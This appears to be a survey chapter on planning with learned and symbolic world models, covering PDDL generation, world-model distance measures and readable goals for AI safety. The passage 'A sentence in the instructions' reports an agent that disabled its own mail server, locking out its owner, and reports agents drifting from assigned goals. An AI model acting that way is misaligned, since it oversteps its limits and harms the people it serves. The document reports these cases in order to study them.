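We also can't learn much from the comparison about how much work it takes to encode knowledge, because people had already written the domain models and goals. The language models replaced only the search. Because the goals and domain models were explicit, a simple program could reject every faulty plan. Few of the tasks people now give to language-model agents come with such a check.

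### Driverless cars in a construction closure

Learned systems don't depend on a list of object types, but their performance can still drop sharply in unfamiliar situations. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play policies almost never caused collisions when the other cars drove the same way they did. The collision rate was about ten times higher among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, which most people would consider easy traffic. Training for longer, up to 100 billion steps, didn't close the gap.

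A similar problem has occurred on real roads. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

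The public reports don't identify which part of the system failed, and Waymo's cars are not purely learned, so the incidents can't be blamed on learning alone. Waymo's own analyses have found far fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers, but the incidents show that a car can drive very well on average and still fail in an unusual place.

The repeated failure is more worrying than the first. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the regulator found that the problem had continued. This may be because closures vary so much, with different cones, barrels, signs and parked trucks, that fixes for known cases don't work on new ones. XCON's developers had the same trouble with unusual orders. A written rule against entering closures would help only if the car could recognise them.

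Hand-written planners struggle with roadworks. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilt work zones from dashcam videos and tested nuPlan's planners in them. PDM-Closed was safe but very conservative, because it follows the centre of the lane, which helps little when cones have moved the lane. A learned planner that had done worse than the best one made up most of the difference after training on work zones from ten cities. To improve PDM-Closed, a programmer would have had to devise a new way of choosing paths.

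Learned systems are still brittle, but they usually fail on cases further from the ordinary, and training on more examples can often extend the range of cases they handle. It is also harder to find where they will fail. Before MYCIN was given any cholera patient, someone reading its vocabulary could have noticed that it had no concept of death. Nobody can tell from reading a driving network that it will mishandle a closed lane, so its developers have to think of the situation and test it, or wait for it to happen on the road.

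## Planning models learned from data or written by language models

A learned model can take a form that people can read and correct, unlike an opaque neural network. A program can work out the preconditions and effects of actions from records of an agent at work and write them in PDDL. Language models can write PDDL from a description in ordinary language. In both cases, only the source of the domain model changes, while the planner and the stated goal stay the same.

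### Learning an action from plans that worked

Suppose nobody has written the delivery robot's `move` action, but someone has recorded the robot carrying out its five-step plan, including every fact that was true before and after each step. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give three rules for working out an action from such a record:

1. If a fact was false before the action, and the action worked anyway, the fact is not a precondition.
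2. If a fact was false afterwards, it is not an effect.
3. If a fact was false before and true afterwards, it must be an effect.

The learner treats "hand empty" and "hand not empty" as separate facts. It starts by assuming that the action requires everything and changes nothing, then uses the rules to remove preconditions and add effects. It considers only facts that involve no objects beyond those the action names, so for `move` it looks at the two rooms, the passage and the robot's hand, and ignores the boxes. The plan contains three moves:

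| Fact before the move | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is in the room it leaves | true | true | true | Must be true |
| Robot is in the room it enters | false | false | false | Must be false |
| Passage is open | true | true | true | Must be true |
| Passage leads to the new room | true | true | true | Must be true |
| Passage also leads back | true | true | true | Must be true |
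| Hand is empty | true | false | false | Doesn't matter |

After step 1 alone, the learner would require an empty hand for moving. At step 3 the robot moves while holding box 1, so the learner drops that requirement. The third rule gives the learner both effects of the hand-written action: the robot is in the new room and no longer in the old one.

The record doesn't always show which conditions an action needs. In the hand-written model, a passage must be open and lead the right way, but it doesn't have to lead back. This robot has only ever used open, two-way passages, so the learner also requires that a passage lead back. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) points out that a fact may hold every time an action is taken and still not be a precondition. Keeping the extra condition is cautious: the robot will refuse a one-way door until some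 record shows a robot going through one, but it will never be sent at a shut door on a wrong guess that doors don't need to be open.

Juba and colleagues prove that any plan made with such a model also works in the real domain, provided their assumptions hold. However, the planner may fail to find a plan for a solvable problem. On twelve competition domains, the learner recovered the true actions from at most two recorded runs.

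### What the learners need

The proof assumes that the predicates already exist, that the learner sees every fact correctly, that an action always has the same result, and that preconditions are simple lists. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games, or for warehouses with reliable sensors. But if a sensor even once wrongly reports the archway as shut while the robot drives through it, the first rule permanently removes "passage is open" from the preconditions. And if glue sometimes holds a box to the floor, but no predicate represents glue, `pick-up` doesn't always have the same result, so the proof doesn't apply.

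Other learners need less information but give weaker results. *Automated Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning* (Jilani, Crampton and colleagues, 2014) compared nine learners. One of them, LOCM, needs only lists of actions from valid plans, with no record of the facts. It treats each kind of object as a machine that switches between states, such as a box that is on the floor or in the gripper. It usually needs many plans, and it can't learn facts that never change, such as which rooms a passage joins. Another, ARMS, can work with most of the intermediate facts missing, but its output is partly guesswork, so Jilani and colleagues recommend it only as an aid to a human modeller. Just two of the nine could handle wrongly recorded actions.

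Later learners have relaxed some of these requirements. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024) describes a method that works out both the predicates and the actions from sequences of actions. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the recorded facts with images. The learner then has to estimate which facts each image shows while it is still working out what the actions do, and each task would be easier with the result of the other.

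All these methods need records from an agent that can already do the job, which a new warehouse won't have. A language model can start from what people have written about similar places. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that uses both sources. A model receives still frames from a robot demonstration and proposes an action's name, preconditions and effects, adding predicates where necessary.

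### From a description to a plan

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes both PDDL files from a description in ordinary language. The description gives the action names, objects, starting position and goal, but the agent has to supply the predicates, preconditions and effects. In one domain, Ring and Peg, a robot arm moves coloured rings to pegs of the same colour. The description omits the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one.

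The agent, PDDLCoder, works like this:

1. It writes a domain file and a problem file.
2. A syntax checker reports any errors, with line numbers.
3. A quick version of the planner LAMA searches for a plan for up to a minute. If it proves that there isn't one, the agent gets clues, such as which actions can never apply.
4. A critic, which is a separate call to the language model, compares the plan with the original description and looks for steps that couldn't work. It doesn't see the PDDL, so it has to judge the plan by the description alone.
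5. The agent edits the files and chooses which check to run next, for up to 50 rounds.

Laule and colleagues then ran each final plan in a separate simulator with hand-written rules for the domain. A plan counted as a success only if every action was possible at the point where it was taken and the final state met the goal. The agent got no feedback from the simulator. It had chosen its own way to describe each domain, so a further language-model step translated its plan into the simulator's actions. This step preserved 98.1% of plans known to be correct, so translation errors may account for one or two of the failures.

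The test had 106 problems in four domains that the researchers had set aside, with plans of between 2 and 557 steps. All the methods in this table used the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Method | Solved | Ring and Peg | Hanoi | Elevator | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% | 93% | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| Direct planning with written reasoning | 74.5% | 97% | 60% | 90% | 56% |
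| Direct planning with self-correction | 69.8% | 83% | 40% | 80% | 69% |
| NL2Plan (earlier PDDL generator, adapted) | 45.3% | 33% | 40% | 70% | 44% |
| VML_PDDL (earlier PDDL generator, adapted) | 34.9% | 33% | 10% | 75% | 28% |

The earlier generators did worse than asking the language model for a plan directly. VML_PDDL had no outside syntax checker, and about half of its files had syntax errors. NL2Plan criticised each plan only once, so it couldn't check whether its correction had worked.

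PDDLCoder's lead over direct planning came from Hanoi and Satellite. On Ring and Peg, direct planning with written reasoning did slightly better. But that method solved no problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the one with the most objects. PDDLCoder's main advantage was probably that a planner stays accurate over long plans.

Laule and colleagues also removed parts of PDDLCoder to see how much each one contributed:

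| Version | Solved, out of 106 | Syntax errors | Plans that failed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95 | 0 | 9 |
| Critic reads the untranslated plan | 87 | 7 | 11 |
| No critic | 73 | 3 | 28 |
| No feedback of any kind | 68 | 12 | 19 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 60 | 19 | 25 |

In the remaining cases, the planner found no plan. The critic made a large difference, especially on Ring and Peg, where the success rate was 40% without it. Without the critic, PDDLCoder also solved fewer problems than direct planning, so writing PDDL and running a planner gave no advantage unless something compared the plans with the description. The fixed-order version did worst, but it was allowed a different number of attempts, so the comparison isn't exact.

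These results depend heavily on the language model. PDDLCoder solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b and none with Llama 4 Scout. Each figure comes from a single run. In all four domains, actions had definite results and the agent had every relevant fact at the start. Hanoi, Elevator and Satellite are standard planning domains, which were probably in the models' training data. DeepSeek v4 Flash also wrote most of the problem descriptions, which may have made them easier for that model to interpret.

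A more important limit is that PDDLCoder wrote a new domain model for every problem, and the simulator tested each model on one plan. So the test doesn't show how many of the 95 successful models would have worked with a different goal.

### Larger problems and damaged models

A short description of a planning problem can require a very long PDDL file. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, which takes tens of thousands of lines to write out. They gave language models a correct domain file and asked for the problem file. In a domain about serving sandwiches to 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash was right 80% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%, but neither could complete the problems with 1,000 children. A model can instead write a short Python program that prints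 the file, and the program stays about the same length however many children there are. The best models scaled perfectly with this method on the main test, which went up to 100 children.

Repair is harder to automate because it involves working out what the domain's author meant. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) used twelve competition domains that other researchers had damaged by randomly adding and removing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. The comparison program searches for the smallest set of changes that passes every test.

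| Repairer | Its changes that were right | Needed changes it found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the tests | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The search program doesn't use the names in the file. A language model can infer from the name `pick-up` that the action probably needs an empty hand, so it is much better at finding what the researchers changed. But it can't guarantee that the repaired planning model passes the tests, and in a domain called Thoughtful both language models passed only 6% of them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest letting a language model rank the possible repairs while a search program makes sure that the tests pass, but they had not yet built this.

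The language models may have seen the undamaged domains in training, and the researchers left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. Still, progress was fast. The best model from 2025 reached 0.53 on a score that combines the first two columns, and the best from 2026 reached 0.85. Both models ran without the tests and used default settings.

The search program's row shows that a model can pass every test and still be wrong. All of its repaired models passed, but on average the program had found fewer than half of the changes they needed.

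### A solvable model need not be a true one

Suppose a language model writes the delivery robot's `move` action and omits the condition that the passage must be open. The files parse, and the planner returns the usual five steps. A critic finds nothing wrong with them, and a simulator accepts them because the door happens to be open. The plan is correct relative to the planning model, and nobody discovers the mistake until someone shuts the door.

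Running a planner catches planning models that allow too little more reliably than those that allow too much. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated delivery problem that omitted the connection between two places. No truck could move, so the planner found no plan, and its report helped the language model add the missing connection. If the language model had invented a road instead, the planner would have used it and reported success.

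To catch a model that allows too much, a tester needs plans that should fail. The delivery robot's three actions have eight preconditions in total, so a basic test set would have eight situations, each with just one precondition false. A program could generate these situations, but someone who knows the robot has to confirm that the action should fail in each. The tests would still cover only the conditions that somebody has listed.

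Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, measure both kinds of mistake by exchanging plans between the generated model and a correct one:

```
score = ½ · (share of the correct model's plans that work in the generated model
           + share of the generated model's plans that work in the correct model)
```

A low first share suggests that the generated model is too strict, and a low second share that it is too permissive. Over eight domains, gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback. The average rose to as much as 72% with feedback derived from the correct model, such as a list of actions, at least one of which must appear in every valid plan. With two kinds of feedback together, gpt-5-mini achieved a perfect score at least once in every domain, but in only 34 of 160 runs overall and one of 20 in one Pac-Man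 domain. A good model that appears so rarely is useful only if someone can recognise it, which the researchers could do because they already had the correct model.

Most people who need a planning model don't have a correct one to compare it with, so researchers have tried substitutes. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) describes a system with a second model that predicts what actions will do. The system runs random sequences of actions in both models and looks for disagreements. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, for example, the generated PDDL allowed a move into a hole in the ice and the second model did not. This method can catch models that are too permissive, but it misses any mistake the two models share.

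A language-model critic is another substitute, and its quality varies. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 generated files by hand, their critic agreed with them on 13, barely better than chance. It rejected eight files that were faithful to the description. In one group of domains, repair lowered the share of files matching the reference from 67% to 57%, perhaps because the critic demanded changes to good files. Their critic ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, and PDDLCoder's critic was evidently much more useful.

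*Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era* (Vallati, Barták and colleagues, 2025) examined how people develop planning models for safety-related applications. It found that language models can help to acquire and formulate knowledge, but that human expertise and external symbolic validators remain indispensable to ensure that the planning model is correct and complete. Language models have improved since then and will make fewer of the mistakes that a careful reader of the domain description could avoid. But if the description omits a fact, such as that a particular door locks at six, somebody has to go and look or ask a person who works there.

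### From writing to checking

Language models now do much of the work of writing planning models. PDDLCoder needs only a short description in English and a list of action names, so its user doesn't have to know PDDL. This is a large change for anyone who avoided planners because planning models were too hard to write.

A language model helps less with knowledge that nobody has put into words. People who write descriptions for it will leave out the same kinds of exceptions that XCON's specialists did. The model can fill in common knowledge, such as how rings stack on a peg, but it can't fill in the fact that staff at one particular plant want incomplete orders left incomplete.

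Checking was already a large part of the work when people wrote models by hand, and it may now take longer for each model because a generated file has no human author who remembers why a condition is there. There is also no settled standard to check the file against. Vallati and McCluskey observe in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* that the notion of quality for such models is not well understood.

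How much of the bottleneck remains therefore depends on what is available to check the model. A games company can run thousands of generated plans in the game itself, so most of its bottleneck may be gone. A hospital has no such simulator, so its staff would have to check the model themselves, and they are probably as busy as the specialists who advised MYCIN's builders.

Much less is known about how much work it takes to maintain these models. The experiments test models soon after a program wrote them, and none follows a model for years, as Digital's staff did with XCON. The repair benchmark comes closest, but random damage is a poor imitation of change in the world. A new machine may need new object types and predicates, but the benchmark did not allow repairs that added predicates.

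Generating a new model from an updated description takes little computation. PDDLCoder read about 173,000 tokens (pieces of words) and wrote about 33,000 for an average problem. But the new model may differ from the old one anywhere, so someone has to test all of it again, as after retraining a network. An edit to the existing file is easier to review. A factory can also regenerate its PDDL from its engineering model, as Nabizada and colleagues do. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour having language models write whole planners in advance. People could then maintain and run these planners with little further help from the language model.

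Any of these might make upkeep cheaper than it was for XCON, but nobody seems to have published figures from a system in use. Much will depend on how quickly people can check changes. Half of XCON's rules changed every year. If a planning model changed as much, people would have to check half of it each year, even if a program wrote the changes quickly.

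## Keeping goals explicit when the world model is learned

When a language model writes a planning model in PDDL, the goal still has its own line, written in terms that the file defines. Most learned world models take other forms. Some are ordinary computer programs, and others are neural networks that describe a scene as a long list of numbers, none of which means "box 1 is in room 3". An agent built on such a model still has an explicit goal if a person can read the goal, replace it without retraining, and predict from it what the agent will pursue. The delivery robot's `(in box1 room3)` meets this test, as long as its model is accurate.

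### A world model in program code

A language model can write a world model in a general programming language such as Python. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built agents that learn a new game like this:

1. Play a few games with random moves and record them.
2. Give a language model the records and the rules in English. It writes functions that list the legal moves, work out the result of a move, detect the end of the game and score the outcome.
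3. Turn each recorded move into tests, and return any failures to the language model for correction.
4. Choose moves with a search program that uses these functions to try out possible continuations.

The agents matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were invented for the study.

The goal here is the scoring function, which a programmer can read. Reversing the scores could make the agent play to lose without changing the rules. But the language model also writes a value function, which estimates how promising an unfinished position is. Lehrach and colleagues had no correct values to test it against, so they generated several versions and picked one by tournament. An agent meant to lose would need a new value function, just as Stockfish would need a new evaluation network.

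In some tasks the agent has to work out the goal as well. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a collection of small abstract games that come without instructions. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes its current guess at the goal as a true-or-false test on the objects it has picked out on the screen. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an earlier agent that also writes its world model as a program. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), this earlier agent revises its program for predicting results separately from its program for predicting rewards. People can read and overwrite a goal written this way, but it is only the agent's guess at what they want.

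In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an agent that keeps a Python model of each game, including a goal check. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the newer gpt-5.6-sol completed every public level. At the highest effort setting, it also completed them with only a written description of each game, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model evidently doesn't need a permanent program to play these games well, although a program is easier for people to run and check. The games came out before gpt-5.6-sol, so its results on unseen games may be worse.

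As with PDDL models, passing every test doesn't make the program right. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of skilled ones. A program without the rule could pass all its tests on random games, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered. But it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them. The chance that N random games never trigger a rule is:

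```
(1 − rarity)ᴺ
```

For this rule, the chance is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. The missing rule determined who won, so the mistake was in the goal itself. The mistake didn't show up in average accuracy, but someone who knew the game could have found it by reading the scoring function.

### A photograph as the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot controller from Meta that takes a photograph as its goal. An encoder trained on internet video turns each camera image into about 360,000 numbers. A predictor estimates how those numbers will change if the arm makes a given movement. It learned this from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. The controller searches for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise this quantity:

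```
‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁
```

Here z is the encoding of the current image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted encoding after the actions, and z_goal is the encoding of the goal photograph. The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the encodings had only three numbers, a prediction of (2, 0, 5) and a goal of (1, 0, 7) would be 3 apart.

To choose a movement, the controller samples 800 candidates, scores them, and samples again around the best ones, for ten rounds. It makes the movement, takes a new picture and starts again. This takes about 16 seconds per movement, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video. In two laboratories absent from the training recordings, the arm grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%.

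Picking an object up and putting it elsewhere worked better, but only with help. A person supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, and the controller switched between the photographs on a fixed schedule. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same design with only the final photograph, and then added a second model that predicts further ahead and produces its own intermediate targets:

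| Controller | Photographs supplied | Cup moved | Box moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 3 | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| With the second model | 1 | 70% | 60% |

The intermediate photographs were thus a plan that a person had made. The second model replaces them with predicted encodings, which people can view only by training another network to turn them into pictures. A later paper, *Slot-JEPA* (2026), describes a model that divides a scene into objects and reports 86.1% success on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1.

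Anyone can inspect and replace a goal photograph, but it is hard to tell from it what the robot will pursue. A photograph of box 1 in room 3 also shows where the robot is standing, whether box 2 is in view and how the light falls, whether or not the owner cares about these details. The symbolic goal `(in box1 room3)` leaves them unspecified. How much each detail in the photograph counts toward reaching the goal depends on the encoder and the distance measure.

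### What the distance rewards

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined this distance in LeWorldModel, a small model of the same general kind. In one test task, a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The distance between encodings rises with the true distance at first, then levels off and eventually falls, so moving away from a distant goal can look like progress. In 26 of 37 failures, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

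Singh then changed only the distance measure. Each version of the planner attempted 50 goals, each 100 steps away, with a reproduction of LeWorldModel and with its developers' original version:

| Distance measure | Average charge for crossing the wall | Goals reached, reproduction | Goals reached, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between encodings | 4% less | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions read from the encodings | No change | 88% | 70% |
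| Learned estimate of the steps needed | 24% more | 98% | 34% |

The measure compares pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall with pairs equally far apart in the same room. The learned estimate worked best in the reproduction because it accounted for the detour through the door. It did worse in the original version, where the predicted encodings were less like the real encodings it was trained on.

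*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem. Measuring distance along paths through neighbouring encodings from the training data raised success on the furthest goals in the two-room task from 27% to 95%. This measure still did better when the real simulator replaced the predictor, so wrong predictions were not the main cause of the problem.

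A bad distance can also hide irreversible damage. A cup that has slid a little and a cup that has tipped over look similar, and Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, shows that three common training methods mix upright and tipped cups together. With goals forty steps away, planners using these methods failed in 38–52% of trials, mostly by causing something irreversible. Hu proposes a distance with a direction:

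```
d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)
```

If an upright cup has the encoding (3, 1) and a tipped one (0, 0), the penalty is 0 for tipping the cup and 4 for setting it upright. The planner adds the two penalties, so it avoids tipping the cup even though nobody wrote a rule against it. The model learned the difference between the two directions from training data in which cups tipped over but never righted themselves.

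### A model trained to predict reward

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned board games and Atari games without a model of their rules. For each action it considers, it predicts a new internal state, the reward, the value of the new state and which actions are likely to be good. It searches through these predictions to choose an action, then uses the search results to improve its later predictions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), training scores only the reward, value and action predictions and never compares MuZero's internal state with what actually happens next.

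Such a model needs only to be value-equivalent to the real environment. For the policies and value estimates V that matter, this has to be the same in both:

```
E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]
```

Here r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward only when box 1 reaches room 3. Its model could predict that reward perfectly without including any information about box 2. If the owner later wanted box 2 moved, the model would have to learn about box 2 in addition to getting a new reward formula. He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, similarly found that MuZero's model was unreliable for policies unlike those it had trained on.

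Dreamer, another family of agents, also learns to reconstruct what it observes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that one version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially arranged sequence of tasks. Removing the reconstruction signal from the training of its internal states hurt performance more than removing the reward signals. Dreamer's model should therefore retain more information that is useful for a new goal. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a later version that learned to obtain diamonds by practising inside its world model, using only recordings as data.

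If the reward changed, Dreamer could in principle practise in the same model, but it would still have to learn a new policy. In both designs, a person may be able to read the reward formula in the training program, but not the learned values and policies that guide the agent.

### A sentence in the instructions

A language-model agent's goal is a written sentence that its owner can read and replace in seconds. But the same network interprets that sentence, predicts the effects of actions and chooses among them, so there is no separate goal test to inspect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. The agent disabled its own mail server, which also stopped its owner from using the server, although it could have asked the other person to change their password.

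The agent's behaviour can also drift from the goal sentence over time. *Technical Report* (2025) gave language-model agents a goal, then had them work towards a different one as a means to it. In one version, they were to make a profit in order to reduce emissions. All the agents drifted further from their original goal when they spent longer on the means, though stronger wording helped. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models resisted such pressure well in a stock-trading simulation. But when they continued from the records of weaker agents that had drifted, they often drifted too, and reading the goal sentence would not have revealed the change because it was still there.

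Each design leaves some of the goal's meaning to a learned part:

| Design | What a person can read | How to change the goal | Learned part that affects its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Scoring function or goal test | Edit the code | Object detector, if the agent uses a camera |
| Photograph | Photograph | Supply another | Encoder, and sometimes the distance measure |
| Reward model | Reward formula, if someone wrote one | Train again | Reward predictor, value estimate and policy |
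| Language-model agent | Sentence | Edit the sentence | The whole network |

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

Even a well-chosen goal and a good distance measure are not enough if the planner can find mistakes in the world model. Suppose a model predicts the final distance to the goal correctly for 999 plans in 1,000, but predicts 1 for the remaining plan when the true distance is 9. This adds only 0.008 to the average error. But a search that tries 300 plans in each of 30 rounds considers 9,000 plans, and about nine of them would have this fault. Because their predicted distance is 1, the search will rank any of them above a good plan with a distance of 2.

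*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also argues that the search keeps returning to actions that look good because of the model's errors. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) adds that training rewards accurate predictions of recorded events, whereas a planner must correctly rank actions, most of which were never taken.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search. On 148 problems that involved moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over 30 rounds, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The planner had found working plans and then replaced them with worse ones that the model scored higher.

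In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The model's own predictions were almost useless for telling good plans from bad ones. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the door problems but lowered success on two other tasks.

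Tian and colleagues instead trained a small second network to infer the total movement between two predicted states. If a plan calls for 10 units of movement but the network infers only 4 from the predicted states, the planner penalises the mismatch. This penalty raised success on the door problems from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time. Some faulty plans had relied on training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Retraining the model on corrected data raised success to 82%.

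Planners also exploit errors in symbolic models, such as a road in a PDDL file that doesn't exist in reality. A person can find and delete that road, but nobody can find the equivalent mistake by reading a neural network's weights.

### When the model's concepts change

A goal can also change its meaning when the model improves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model is more accurate, but its goal refers to something the model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes.

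He proposes translating the goal through a map φ, which gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one:

```
value(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · value(old state)
```

To find φ, a program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model replace the other. It translates a state into the other model, applies an action there and translates the result back. The translated result should be close to what the first model predicts, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

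De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. The last column below applies his map to a goal he did not test:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
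| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, probably because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. The other goal becomes vague because the middle cells look alike, and the map can't be used to tell whether whoever set the goal would accept cell 3. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Defining goals by sensor readings or rewards would avoid the need to translate them, but he rejects this because people care about the world rather than the readings.

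Replacing part of a learned model has a similar effect. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a robot planner that takes its goal as a sentence. The planner predicts what a video of each possible movement would show, and a separate network scores how well the prediction matches the sentence. The planner completed 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and objects. To test the scoring alone, they gave the planner the true outcome of each movement instead of a prediction. It then completed 93% of the tasks with the original scoring network, 33% with a smaller network from the same family, and none with a network of an older design. The sentences and outcomes were the same each time, so the difference came from how the networks matched them.

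Li and colleagues compared separate networks, not one robot before and after an update, but an owner who installed a different network could see the same kind of change. People can still read a photograph or sentence after an update, so they can check whether the robot still acts on it as they intended. A goal stored only as an encoding may be meaningless in the new network.

### Is a readable goal worth having?

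Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for explicit objectives in a 2022 position paper. He proposed agents with a learned world model and a separate module that scores predicted outcomes. These agents would search for actions whose predicted outcomes score well. Designers could then add a penalty for a dangerous outcome, and it would apply to every later decision without retraining. LeCun also helped build the hierarchical version of V-JEPA 2's planner.

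Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proof as well as a readable objective. Their design has a world model, a safety specification that states what must hold, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

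For the delivery robot, the specification might be that its charge never falls below 20. If the model allows each move to use 8 to 14 units and the robot starts with 50, a verifier can prove that two moves are safe, because at least 22 units will remain. It can't prove this for three. The guarantee fails if a move through wet paint uses 20 units, which is outside the model's range. Like a plan's correctness, this guarantee is relative to the model, but it is stronger.

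The main objection is that a readable goal gives limited assurance if nobody can read the concepts in it. "Never drive towards a person" is clear, but the robot will apply it only to whatever its network classifies as a person. A proof about the network's output does not protect someone the network fails to recognise. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found that encoders can omit physical information that planning needs. A goal cannot refer to this missing information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and notes that they remain hard to build.

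The 2026 experiments support this objection, but they also show why separate objectives are useful. Because the distance measure was a separate part, Singh could trace the failures to it and fix them on a laptop without retraining the model. Tian and colleagues could likewise repair just the planner. A policy that goes straight from images to actions would have had no distance measure to replace.

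People can also make some of the concepts readable. Singh recovered the dot's position from the encoding almost exactly with a simple linear formula, and a planner that used this position did better in the original model than one that used a learned distance. This was easy because the world had only one moving dot. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a symbolic description alongside their predictive model, for a verifier to use. This is still mostly a research programme, and someone would have to check that the symbols match the world.

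A written goal is worth having, but its value depends on how well people have tested the learned parts that interpret it. For example, engineers can test a robot's person detector on thousands of labelled pictures from the building where the robot will work, and measure how often it misses someone. They would need to repeat those tests whenever they replaced the detector, even if the robot's written rule about people stayed the same.
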